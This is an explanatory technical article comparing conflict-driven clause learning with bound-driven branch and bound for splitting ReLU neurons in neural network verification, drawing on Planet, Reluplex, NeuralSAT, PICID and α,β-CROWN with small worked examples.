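# Whether conflict-driven clause learning helps case splitting on ReLU activations

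## Splitting ReLU neurons and learning from conflicts: the background

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in some region, or finding an input on which it fails. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On each input, a ReLU neuron therefore behaves as one of two linear functions, and a verifier that must give a definite answer has to search through combinations of these two cases across neurons. SAT solvers, which decide whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment, also search through combinations of two-way choices. Since the mid-1990s, successful SAT solvers have stored a new constraint, called a learned clause, whenever a line of search fails. Most leading network verifiers do not store learned clauses, and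 researchers disagree about how much doing so would help.

### The verification query

A query consists of a network, an input region and the negation of the property to be proved. In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) write the query as the formula α ∧ φ_in ∧ ¬φ_out, where α describes the network, φ_in the input region and φ_out the property. The answer is SAT if some assignment satisfies the formula, and that assignment is a counterexample to the property. Otherwise the answer is UNSAT and the property holds.

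Robustness is the usual example. The region contains every image whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most ε, and the property requires the correct label to score higher than every other label throughout the region. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, append layers to the network so that such a property holds exactly when the new scalar output is positive everywhere in the region. Verification then means checking whether the minimum of that output is positive. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so every known complete method, meaning one that always reaches the right answer given enough time, takes exponential time in the worst case.

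A network from Duong and colleagues' paper is small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons and one output:

- x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
- x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1

The property is x₅ ≤ 0, so the query asks for an input that makes x₅ positive.

### Phases and the relaxation of an unstable neuron

A ReLU with input c and output d has two phases. In the active phase, c ≥ 0 and d = c; in the inactive phase, c ≤ 0 and d = 0. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the network is a linear function, and solving a single linear program (LP) determines whether a counterexample with those phases exists. With n neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ such programs.

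The verifier can use bounds to avoid many case distinctions. If c cannot fall below zero anywhere in the region, the neuron is stable and needs none. In the example, simple interval arithmetic bounds the input of x₃ between −0.5 and 2.5 and the input of x₄ between −4 and 2. Both ranges include negative and positive values, so both neurons are unstable.

For an unstable neuron the verifier can put a linear approximation in place of the exact function. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses three inequalities, given a lower bound l and an upper bound u on c:

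d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 2, the third inequality becomes d ≤ 2(c + 1)/3. The three inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the true ReLU runs along its two lower edges. The error is largest at c = 0, where the real output is 0 but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 2/3. At c = 1 the real output is 1, and the triangle allows values from 1 to 4/3. An LP solver looking for a counterexample can use these points that the real ReLU can't produce, and the errors of many neurons add up on the way to the output. If the relaxed network has no counterexample, the real one has none either. But if the relaxed network has one, the real network may still have none.

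Fixing the phase removes the error for that neuron. In the active case, c lies between 0 and 2 and d = c, so the triangle shrinks to the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2). In the inactive case, it shrinks to the segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0). Together, the two segments are the exact graph of the function. Each case also adds an inequality, c ≥ 0 or c ≤ 0 respectively, which cuts away part of the input region and may tighten the bounds of other neurons.

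### One round of branch and bound

Branch and bound keeps a list of subproblems. The verifier repeatedly takes one from the list, splits it, and computes a bound on the output for each part. If the bound proves the property for a part, the verifier closes that part; otherwise it puts the part back on the list to be split later. The search ends if the verifier finds a real counterexample. Verifiers differ in how they choose the next subproblem, choose the split, and compute the bound. Bunel and colleagues use this scheme to describe earlier tools with quite different origins. The bounds can come from an LP solver or from bound propagation, which needs less computation and passes linear inequalities through the network layer by layer.

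On the small example the first bound is x₅ ≤ 1, which does not exclude a positive output. Suppose the verifier splits x₄.

With x₄ inactive the output is −x₃ − 1, and since x₃ cannot be negative, x₅ ≤ −1. That subproblem is closed.

With x₄ active, the split adds x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Because x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be at least 0. The input of x₃ is then at least 0.5, so x₃ is stable without a split of its own. Interval bounds give only x₅ ≤ 0.5, which is still too weak. But both neurons are now linear, and substituting their formulas gives x₅ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, whose largest value over the region is −0.5. This proves the property for the second subproblem too. The whole proof takes one split and two leaves, while a full enumeration of phases would have had four leaves.

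A verifier can also split the input region, for example by halving the range of x₁. Bunel and colleagues found this very effective for networks with few inputs but often inadequate for large ones, such as convolutional networks for images. The comparison with SAT solving concerns splits on neurons, because each is a choice between two fixed alternatives, active or inactive, that can come up again anywhere in the search.

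### Learning from conflicts in a SAT solver

SAT solvers take a formula made up of clauses, all of which must be true. A clause is a set of literals, at least one of which must be true, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The older search procedure, DPLL (after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), picks a variable and guesses its value. It then applies unit propagation, which sets the remaining literal in a clause to true whenever all the others are false. If every literal in some clause is false, the solver has reached a conflict, so it undoes its latest guess and tries the other value. DPLL keeps no record of why the guess failed, so it may run into the same contradiction repeatedly in other parts of the search tree.

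Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) adds that record. Duong and colleagues illustrate it with four clauses, and the University of Washington's *CDCL*, a course page on SAT solving, sets the same graph as an exercise:

- C1: ¬v₁ ∨ v₂
- C2: ¬v₁ ∨ v₃ ∨ v₅
- C3: ¬v₂ ∨ v₄
- C4: ¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₄

Solvers give each decision a numbered level. Suppose the solver made v₅ false at level 3, decided two unrelated variables at levels 4 and 5, and now makes v₁ true at level 6. C1 forces v₂ to be true, and C3 then forces v₄ to be true. Because v₁ is true and v₅ is false, C2 has two false literals, so it forces v₃ to be true. C4 then fails because v₃ and v₄ are both true.

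The solver has kept all this in an implication graph. Its nodes are the assignments, and each arrow leads from an assignment to one that it helped to force, labelled with the clause responsible. Conflict analysis walks the graph backwards from the failed clause by resolution, a rule that takes two clauses containing β and ¬β and merges them into one without β. Starting from C4 and resolving with C2 on v₃ gives ¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₄ ∨ v₅. Resolving that with C3 on v₄ gives ¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂ ∨ v₅, and a last step with C1 on v₂ leaves

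¬v₁ ∨ v₅.

The analysis stops here because only one literal, ¬v₁, still belongs to the current level. Such a clause is called asserting because it forces a new assignment as soon as the solver goes back far enough. The solver backjumps to level 3, the second-highest level in the clause. There v₅ is still false, so the new clause makes v₁ false by unit propagation. The backjump also undoes the decisions at levels 4 and 5, which played no part in the conflict but which DPLL would have kept.

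The gain depends on how much shorter the learned clause is than the list of decisions that led to the conflict. Here the learned clause has two literals and excludes one assignment in four, whereas a clause negating all six decisions would exclude only one in 64. The learned clause also holds throughout the search, whatever order the solver later chooses, because resolution derives only consequences of the original formula. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) describes a refinement that also aims for shorter clauses. The most effective solvers stop resolving at the first "unique implication point", the node nearest the conflict through which every path from the latest decision to the conflict must pass. In the graph above, that node is v₁ itself. In one of the chapter's examples, the refinement shortens the learned clause from three literals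 to two.

CDCL solvers also use learned clauses when they restart and when they choose the next variable. A solver restarts periodically, dropping all its decisions but keeping the learned clauses, so that it can try another order without repeating the same conflicts. In the scheme that the University of Washington page describes for choosing variables, a literal's score rises whenever it appears in a new learned clause, and all scores decay over time, which keeps the search focused on recent conflicts.

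Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, credit backjumping, learning and restarts for much of the progress that let solvers decide industrial formulas with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses. They give equal credit to better implementation, above all a method of unit propagation in which the solver watches two literals per clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. Fast propagation is part of why solvers can handle so many stored clauses.

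### DPLL(T): adding arithmetic

A ReLU network computes with real numbers, so it is not a Boolean formula. DPLL(T), the architecture that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues introduced for formulas with arithmetic and other theories (the T), splits the work between two solvers. A SAT solver treats each inequality as a Boolean variable, ignoring the arithmetic, and chooses which ones to make true. A theory solver, which for linear arithmetic can be an LP solver, checks whether the chosen inequalities can all hold at once.

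*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the example formula x ≥ 10 ∧ (x < 0 ∨ y ≥ 0), which the SAT solver treats as p ∧ (q ∨ r). The solver first tries making p and q true. The theory solver rejects this assignment because no x is both at least 10 and below 0, so the clause ¬p ∨ ¬q is added to the formula. The next assignment, with q false and r true, passes the check with x = 10 and y = 0.

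If the SAT solver had proposed p, q and r together, negating the whole proposal would have produced ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r. That clause is correct but weaker than necessary, because r has nothing to do with the contradiction. A good theory solver therefore returns an explanation, which is a subset of the literals that is already inconsistent. It can also report implied literals before a conflict occurs. For example, once p is true, arithmetic alone rules out q, so the theory solver can send ¬q to the SAT solver along with the reason. This is called theory propagation, and it is the arithmetic counterpart of unit propagation on clauses.

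In *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories*, Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues argue that when a theory contains case distinctions, the theory solver should hand them to the SAT engine instead of working through them internally. A ReLU is such a case distinction, and giving each neuron a Boolean variable exposes the distinction to the SAT engine.

### How the two searches correspond

Let vᵢ be true when neuron xᵢ is active and false when it is inactive. The steps of branch and bound then have counterparts in DPLL(T).

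| SAT or SMT search | ReLU verification | In the two-neuron example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Phase of a neuron | v₄: x₄ is active |
| Decision | Split | Try x₄ inactive |
| Theory propagation | Bounds stabilise a neuron | x₄ active forces x₃ active |
| Conflict | Closed subproblem | x₄ inactive gives x₅ ≤ −1 |

Researchers have used the correspondence in both directions. Bunel and colleagues describe two verifiers built on SMT ideas, Reluplex and Ehlers's tool Planet, as forms of branch and bound. Ehlers compares Planet's phase inference with unit propagation. After each decision, Planet propagates bounds through the network and fixes every neuron whose phase the bounds now determine. Each pass takes time linear in the size of the network, far less than an LP call.

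The run on the small network can also be written as clauses. Closing the inactive branch of x₄ yields the one-literal clause v₄. In the other branch, the propagation gives ¬v₄ ∨ v₃ and the final refutation gives ¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₄. Resolving these two gives ¬v₄, which contradicts v₄, so the answer is UNSAT. NeuralSAT, Duong and colleagues' clause-learning verifier, reaches the answer this way, but the clauses save no work here. Branch and bound closes the same two leaves, because its next step was already to flip the split on x₄. A learned clause can help only if the combination of phases it rules out would come up again elsewhere in the tree, under other decisions.

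The match for conflicts is also less close than the table suggests. An implication graph lists the assignments behind each step, but when a verifier closes a subproblem using bounds, it gets a number that holds under all the decisions on the path. Negating all these decisions gives a trivial clause that excludes only the subproblem just closed. To shorten the clause, the verifier must identify which phases the arithmetic needed, for example from a Farkas certificate, a set of multipliers that combines linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

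A larger difference is in the clauses the solver starts with. An industrial SAT instance may have millions, and the solver draws most of its inferences from them. In the four-clause example, a single decision on v₁ fixed three more variables before the solver had learned anything. NeuralSAT's initial formula contains one clause per neuron, vᵢ ∨ ¬vᵢ, which is true whatever the phase. Planet uses two variables per ReLU and clauses that make exactly one of them true. Neither encoding relates one neuron to another, so at the start no decision about one neuron can fix another by unit propagation. The dependencies between neurons are all in the weights, and the verifier has to compute them by bound propagation or an LP call. Ehlers reports that Planet spends most of its running time on LP solving.

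## The view that verifiers should learn from conflicts

A ReLU verifier starts without clauses that relate one neuron to another, so researchers who favour clause learning want it to learn them during the search. Whenever the solver refutes a combination of phases arithmetically, it can store a clause connecting the neurons involved, and unit propagation can apply that clause later with almost no computation. A verifier that doesn't keep the result may have to refute the same combination again, with new bounds or another LP call, each time it turns up under different decisions. Planet, one of the earliest dedicated tools, stored such clauses in 2017.

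### Planet: a SAT solver over phases

Ehlers built Planet from the SAT solver MiniSat and the LP solver GLPK. MiniSat chooses ReLU phases and performs unit propagation, clause learning and backtracking. GLPK works on a single linear program for the whole network, in which a triangular relaxation replaces each unstable ReLU. Before the search, Planet adds the negated property to this program, minimises and maximises the value of each neuron, and uses the new bounds to narrow the triangles, repeating this while it still helps. Because the program includes the negated property, the bounds only have to cover possible counterexamples, so they can be tighter than bounds on the network alone.

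During the search, Planet first runs the steps that take little computation. It alternates unit propagation on the stored clauses with phase inference from bounds until neither fixes the phase of another neuron. Phase inference can also run backwards through the network. Suppose two ReLUs feed a max-pooling node, which outputs the larger of their values, and the bounds require that node to output at least 0.5. If one of the ReLUs is inactive, the other must be active.

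Planet calls GLPK only when no more of these steps apply, to check whether the phases chosen so far are feasible in the relaxed network. If they aren't, a procedure called elastic filtering drops phases that the contradiction doesn't need. Planet then stores a clause that excludes the remaining combination and keeps it across restarts. If the phases are feasible, MiniSat makes another decision. Once MiniSat has fixed every phase, any solution is a counterexample.

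Planet also gets clauses from checks that succeed. Ehlers uses GLPK to minimise the total output of the ReLUs whose phases are still open. If the minimum is above zero, those neurons can't all be inactive under the current choices, and Planet can store that fact as a clause. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two unstable ReLUs and a counterexample needs an output of at least 1. Either neuron may be inactive, but not both, which gives the clause v₁ ∨ v₂. Separate bounds on the two neurons can't express this, since each neuron's output may still be zero.

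### Reluplex and splitting on demand

A general SMT solver encodes each ReLU as a disjunction and leaves the SAT engine to enumerate the cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, observed that this blows up exponentially in practice as well as in theory, and wanted to keep the ReLU phases out of the SAT engine for as long as possible. Reluplex therefore tries to delay case splits, as Albarghouthi explains. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs, with steps that handle ReLUs directly. It represents each neuron as a pair of variables, one for the input and one for the output, lets them violate the ReLU constraint temporarily, and repairs them later.

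Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two hidden neurons that reproduces its input for inputs between 0 and 1. The query requires an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at zero, so Reluplex first raises the output to 0.5. The equation for the output then forces the first neuron to output 0.5 while its input is still 0. Reluplex fixes this mismatch by raising the neuron's input to 0.5 and adjusts the network's input to match. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, so the search finds a solution without splitting either neuron. The implementation splits a neuron only after repairing it five times.

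For these late splits, Reluplex uses splitting on demand, handing the case distinction to the SAT engine. Duong and colleagues use the term to mean nearly the opposite, pushing the ReLU disjunctions down into the theory solver. They argue that Planet and Reluplex both did this and so gave up clause learning, theory propagation and restarts, which they regard as central to the scalability of SMT solvers.

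The charge is wrong about Planet, which has Boolean variables for phases, infers phases from bounds and keeps its conflict clauses across restarts. It is partly right about Reluplex, which keeps the ReLU constraints in the theory solver until a split becomes necessary. But Reluplex also derives tighter bounds as it runs, and these fix many phases without a split, much as theory propagation would. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often eliminated the rest.

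Reluplex also analyses conflicts. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, Reluplex can trace the contradiction to the split that caused it. In Katz and colleagues' example, the solver has made eight nested splits when it finds a contradiction that stems from the fifth, so it backjumps, undoing the eighth, seventh and sixth at once. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes both Planet and Reluplex as using conflict analysis to discover combinations of splits that can't succeed. However, Katz and colleagues' own account describes only undoing splits, not storing a clause for use elsewhere in the tree.

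Duong and colleagues, whose tool competes with Marabou, report that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, doesn't learn clauses. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, including Barrett and Katz, who also created Reluplex, present clause learning as a new addition to Marabou.

Clause learning alone was not enough. General-purpose SMT solvers have it and did badly on ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues gave four of them eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Katz and colleagues blame the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic. Ehlers found Yices too slow for practical use on his collision-avoidance queries unless he added Planet's linear approximation to the formula. The strongest version of the view is therefore that verifiers should combine clause learning with good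 bounds, and Duong and colleagues designed NeuralSAT to provide both.

### How NeuralSAT searches

NeuralSAT starts with Boolean abstraction, which gives every hidden neuron one variable for its phase. Each round of the main loop begins with unit propagation on the clauses collected so far. The theory solver then performs what Duong and colleagues call deduction. An LP solver checks the linear constraints of the neurons with fixed phases and ignores the ReLU constraints of the others. If it finds no contradiction, NeuralSAT tightens the input ranges and propagates bounds through the network to the output. An infeasible linear program counts as a conflict, and so do bounds that rule out a violation of the property.

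If there is no conflict, NeuralSAT checks every open neuron and fixes those whose phase the new bounds determine. SMT researchers consider such exhaustive theory propagation inefficient, but in NeuralSAT it adds only about 4% to the running time on average, because the verifier must bound the hidden neurons anyway to bound the output.

NeuralSAT then chooses a neuron to split. Its heuristic, filtered smart branching, quickly estimates the output bounds that would result from splitting each open neuron. It selects the neuron whose split would bring the solver closest to a proof. NeuralSAT picks at random which phase to try first.

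On the two-neuron network, the loop runs four times:

| Round | Phases fixed at the start | Deduction | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | x₅ ≤ 1, so a violation is possible | Decide x₄ inactive, at level 1 |
| 2 | x₄ inactive | x₅ ≤ −1, a conflict | Learn v₄ and return to level 0 |
| 3 | x₄ active, by unit propagation | x₅ ≤ 0.5 and x₃ ≥ 0.5 | Fix x₃ active, still at level 0 |
| 4 | x₃ and x₄ active | The linear program is infeasible | Learn ¬v₄ and answer UNSAT |

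The search can stop at the conflict in the fourth round because phases at level 0 follow from the query itself, so there is no decision to undo. Finding the cause of the conflict is easy in this example because x₄ is the only neuron that NeuralSAT decides. A tighter relaxation would have made the split unnecessary. With Ehlers's triangles on both neurons, the largest possible x₅ is 0, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which already proves the property.

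In a larger search, NeuralSAT analyses conflicts and backjumps as a SAT solver does. Duong and colleagues illustrate the intended benefit with a small search tree. Suppose the solver has stored the clause v₂ ∨ v₃ and later makes x₂ inactive. Unit propagation then makes x₃ active, so the solver never opens the branch in which both are inactive, which branch and bound with the same bounds and order of splits would have to open and refute. Duong and colleagues also argue that clauses exclude more assignments as networks grow.

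NeuralSAT restarts after processing 300 assignments or spending 50 seconds on the current run. It keeps the learned clauses and tries a different order of splits. When testing this feature, Duong and colleagues allowed at most three restarts. An early split on an unhelpful neuron can make everything below it in the tree harder to search, and a restart lets the solver abandon that split. Duong and colleagues expect little benefit from restarting ordinary branch and bound, since the new run would keep nothing from the old one and would amount to rerunning the verifier with another random seed. Restarts are perhaps the best argument for learning in a verifier whose branching heuristic makes mistakes, because they give learned clauses a use beyond better backtracking.

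On small problems, such as aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, NeuralSAT can split the input ranges instead of searching over phases. A conflict found in one part of the input region may depend on that part's limits, so a clause that records only phases may not hold in another part.

### Clause learning in later versions of NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT entered VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, in 2023. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists neuron stability, parallel beam search and restarting strategies as NeuralSAT's new features. Of these, only restarts directly use learned clauses. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed another clause-learning verifier, DeepCDCL, which manages its clauses asynchronously.

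*NeuralSAT*, a 2025 tool paper by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, keeps the same basic loop, in which the tool analyses conflicts, stores clauses and retains them across restarts. After choosing a neuron, however, the tool now explores both of its phases in parallel. When a conflict closes one subproblem, the search continues in the others, and the subproblems can exchange learned clauses. In the sequential algorithm, a learned clause determines how far the solver goes back and which phase it tries next. The parallel search already has the opposite phase open, as in branch and bound, so a clause saves work only if it fixes a phase or closes a subproblem elsewhere.

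Neuron stabilisation uses the theory solver to shrink the same search tree. NeuralSAT sets up mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), linear programs in which some variables must be integers, to determine whether a neuron always has the same phase. If it does, the search doesn't need to split on that neuron. Duong and colleagues implemented this in fewer than 100 lines of code, which they cite as evidence that the DPLL(T) design is easy to extend.

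Duong and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's largest improvements over the 2024 version to the two newest optimisations in their 2025 paper, neither of which involves clauses. For networks with many outputs, NeuralSAT handles several output constraints together and accepts looser bounds to save memory. For networks with small fully connected layers, it tries to solve the whole problem as a MILP before starting the DPLL(T) search, which they say takes more computation. On NeuralSAT's project page, the developers attribute its efficiency to its use of multicore processors and graphics processors (GPUs).

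*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still describe NeuralSAT as a combination of CDCL and a theory solver that uses abstraction. Both list the same code commit, so either the competition version didn't change or nobody updated the entry. Clause learning thus remains part of NeuralSAT's design. But apart from restarts, the improvements that its developers highlight after 2023 come from parallel search, better handling of bounds and MILP solving.

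### The case for a separate SAT solver

Isac and colleagues make an argument about architecture that would hold even if individual clauses pruned little. They complain that most modern verifiers either mix Boolean and arithmetic reasoning completely or separate them "so that very little information flows between the two". They prefer the division of labour in SMT solvers, and in PICID the SAT solver CaDiCaL searches over phases while Marabou serves as the theory solver. They expect this separation to make the two kinds of reasoning easier to distinguish, let the verifier benefit from advances in SAT solving, and allow other theory solvers to be used later.

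Planet divided the work similarly, but Ehlers had to modify MiniSat's main search procedure to do so. PICID uses IPASIR-UP, a general interface between SAT solvers and theory solvers that CaDiCaL already supports. CaDiCaL notifies Marabou when it assigns a phase, opens a new decision level or backtracks, and Marabou restores its data to match. CaDiCaL can also query Marabou for further phases that the bounds imply. When Marabou refutes an assignment, it returns a conflict clause. CaDiCaL handles unit propagation and resolution on the stored clauses, so Marabou's developers don't have to reimplement them.

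A verifier that adopts this design can also use the SAT solver's methods for choosing variables and scheduling restarts. The interface also lets the theory solver choose the next neuron, which is useful if a heuristic based on bounds makes better choices than one based on recent conflicts. However, for every phase the theory solver derives, it must be able to identify earlier phases that imply it, and a verifier that only computes bounds doesn't automatically keep that information.

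In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Isac and colleagues also argue that using a SAT solver makes it easier to state properties about hidden neurons. VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, gives access only to a network's inputs and outputs, so anyone who wants to state a condition on hidden neurons usually has to modify the network to expose them as outputs. If the verifier already has a Boolean variable for each ReLU's phase, the user can write the condition as a propositional formula and give it to the SAT solver.

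Isac and colleagues apply this to neural activation patterns, which require some neurons to be active and others to be inactive. In the two-neuron network, the pattern "x₃ active, x₄ inactive" is v₃ ∧ ¬v₄, and its negation is the clause ¬v₃ ∨ v₄. A query can combine patterns and their negations, for example by asking for a counterexample that follows one pattern but not another. With the negated pattern in the formula, deciding that x₃ is active forces x₄ to be active before any conflict occurs. Isac and colleagues therefore expected CDCL to help significantly on properties with complex Boolean structure.

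User-added clauses also change when the search may stop. In a query without them, such as a plain robustness query, every learned clause follows from the network and the property. Any counterexample Marabou finds therefore satisfies all the learned clauses, and Marabou can return it before every phase is assigned. When the user has added clauses, Marabou must check those too, because an input can violate the property without matching the pattern they require.

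## The view that tight bounds and good branching leave little for learning

NeuralSAT and PICID add SAT-style clause learning to neural network verification. α,β-CROWN, another complete verifier, has no Boolean solver and learns no clauses in its basic form. Before splitting a subproblem, it tries to compute a bound tight enough to close it. If that fails, it estimates which split would improve the bound most.

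This design suggests an argument against clause learning, though it is more an inference from how such tools work than a thesis their developers defend. A learned clause saves work only if the search would otherwise meet the same refuted combination again. Tight bounds refute combinations high in the tree, before they can recur under many different decisions, and good branching splits early on the neurons responsible for a contradiction. If both work well, few conflicts repeat. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) make the narrower claim that a more precise bounding method substantially reduces the number of splits, and splitting takes exponential time.

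Constraint programmers distinguish two kinds of solver effort, look-ahead and look-back. Look-ahead is what a solver does before it extends an assignment, such as choosing the next variable and propagating consequences. Look-back is what it does after a dead end, when it decides how far to return (backjumping) and what to record (clause learning).

### Splits as multipliers in bound propagation

Bound propagation computes a lower bound on a network's output. It starts with the output as a linear expression in the last hidden layer, then works backwards layer by layer, replacing each unstable ReLU with a linear bound, until only the inputs remain. The minimum of this expression over the input region can then be found with simple arithmetic. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for the slopes of the lower bounds on unstable neurons. The verifier can adjust these slopes to tighten the output bound.

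Splitting a ReLU neuron removes its relaxation error and adds an inequality, c ≥ 0 or c ≤ 0, on the neuron's input. Plain bound propagation easily handles the first effect but ignores the second, so it still minimizes over the whole input region, including inputs that violate the split. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) identifies this as the weakness of earlier verifiers based on bound propagation, which either accepted loose bounds or passed the inequalities to a slow LP solver.

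The remedy is to add each inequality to the expression being minimised, weighted by a multiplier β ≥ 0. For a neuron split as active, the verifier subtracts βc. Since βc is at least zero wherever the split holds, subtracting it cannot raise the expression there, and the minimum is still a valid lower bound. For an inactive neuron, the verifier adds βc instead. MN-BaB, the verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, uses the same method and adjusts all the multipliers by gradient ascent. The verifier can stop adjusting at any point because every non-negative value gives a sound bound.

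The two-neuron network from the background section shows the effect. Write c₃ = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 and c₄ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 for the inputs of the two neurons, and suppose the verifier has split x₄ as active. Without a multiplier, the lower bound on c₃ over the whole region is −0.5, so x₃ stays unstable. With β = 0.5 the expression becomes

c₃ − 0.5c₄ = 1.5 − x₁,

which is at least 0.5 because x₁ is at most 1. The neuron x₃ is therefore active. That is the bound that case-by-case reasoning gave earlier, but here it comes without an LP call.

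The multipliers can also be used to show that a combination of phases is impossible. If the verifier had fixed x₄ as active and x₃ as inactive, every admissible input would need c₃ ≤ 0 and c₄ ≥ 0, which gives c₃ − 0.5c₄ ≤ 0. But this expression is always at least 0.5. Adding t times the expression to any objective raises the lower bound by at least 0.5t, so the bound grows without limit as t grows, and the verifier can close the subproblem.

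One procedure can therefore both refute subproblems and stabilise other neurons, as a theory solver does in DPLL(T). It doesn't necessarily do both after every split, because the pass that bounds the output doesn't bound every hidden neuron, and the verifier has to run the procedure for those as well. Bunel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Updating all the hidden bounds gives the tightest relaxation but may take too long, and on some problems updating a few layers is enough. A verifier that keeps old hidden bounds to save time will miss some of the neurons its splits have stabilised.

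Bunel and colleagues compared their method, reluBaB, with Planet, which learns clauses. Their method splits on ReLUs and uses the same triangular relaxation as Planet, but it recomputes all the hidden bounds in every subproblem, while Planet keeps one approximation of the network. On the deep aircraft collision-avoidance networks, reluBaB did significantly better, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the recomputed bounds. The result favours recomputing bounds over learning clauses, but the test doesn't isolate that difference, because reluBaB called the commercial solver Gurobi while Planet used GLPK, which is potentially slower. On a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions, Planet was extremely fast and reluBaB was much slower than the other methods.

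### Choosing the split by its expected effect

Any bounding method leaves some subproblems open, and the verifier must then choose a neuron to split. The most direct form of look-ahead would try each candidate in both phases, compute the two bounds, and keep the candidate with the best bounds. This takes up to two backward passes per unstable neuron, and a large network may have thousands of unstable neurons.

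BaBSR, the heuristic that Bunel and colleagues propose, replaces the trial with an estimate. It gives a neuron with input bounds l and u the score

s = | min( r·ν·b, (r − 1)·ν·b ) − (ul/(u − l))·max(ν, 0) |, where r = u/(u − l).

Here b is the neuron's bias, the constant in its input. The number ν, computed in the backward pass, measures how the output bound depends on the neuron. The first term estimates how fixing the phase would change the bias's contribution. The second term contains −ul/(u − l), the largest error of the triangular relaxation, which occurs at c = 0. This error counts only when ν is positive, which means the bound relies on the upper side of the triangle.

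In the two-neuron network, x₄ has bounds −4 and 2, bias −1 and ν = 1. Its largest relaxation error is 4/3 and its bias term is −1/3, which add up to a score of 1. For x₃, ν is −1, so the relaxation error contributes nothing and the bias term alone gives a score of 5/6. BaBSR would therefore choose x₄, and splitting on x₄ closed both branches in the worked run.

A single backward pass yields the scores of all neurons, because they share the same ν values. The scores lose some accuracy because Bunel and colleagues neglect the effect of a split on earlier layers, and they found the scores a poor guide when all of them are close to zero. In that case they fall back on other rules, such as a random choice that favours some layers. They also accept loose hidden bounds on convolutional networks, where refining them with an LP solver is infeasible. This leads to many more branches, but each takes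 much less time, and they often found the tradeoff worthwhile. Verifiers of this kind don't always have the tight bounds that the argument against learning depends on.

Filtered smart branching, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2021, comes closer to actually trying each split. It shortlists splits using quickly computed scores, then computes a fast bound for both sides of each one. NeuralSAT, the leading clause-learning verifier, uses the same heuristic, so it relies on look-ahead too.

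Splitting a neuron removes its own error from the output bound, but it also tightens the bounds of later neurons, which improves their relaxations. Earlier scores left out this indirect effect, and *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) includes it. Suppose a later neuron has an upper bound of 2, and 0.5 of that is error passed on from the candidate. The split then counts as removing a quarter of the later neuron's error, and the candidate receives a quarter of the later neuron's score. The calculation works back from the last hidden layer, so a score can include improvements that pass through several layers. In Boolean terms, the heuristic prefers decisions that lead to a lot of propagation.

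A better bound can also make an old heuristic less suitable. MN-BaB uses linear constraints over several neurons at once, which capture interactions that separate triangle relaxations miss. BaBSR and filtered smart branching don't account for these constraints, so Ferrari and colleagues wrote a heuristic that does. It favours neurons to which the active constraints are most sensitive, as measured by the constraints' multipliers. They also adjust the expected improvement from each split to reflect how long the resulting subproblems will take to bound.

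### Why a verifier might not want VSIDS

CDCL solvers usually choose variables with VSIDS ("variable state independent decaying sum"), the scoring scheme from the background section that favours literals from recent learned clauses. VSIDS scores don't depend on the current state of the formula, so they don't reflect what a decision would achieve in that state.

This tradeoff works well for SAT solvers. Trying one variable means running unit propagation twice, and a solver that makes thousands of decisions per second doesn't have time to try many candidates for each one. In a verifier, by contrast, computing the bound takes most of the time, and a BaBSR score uses quantities that the bound computation has already produced, so look-ahead adds very little time.

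VSIDS also needs short conflict explanations to be informative. A trivial clause contains every decision on the refuted path, so VSIDS raises all their scores equally, whether or not they contributed to the conflict. Over time the scores would mostly reflect how often the verifier has split each neuron.

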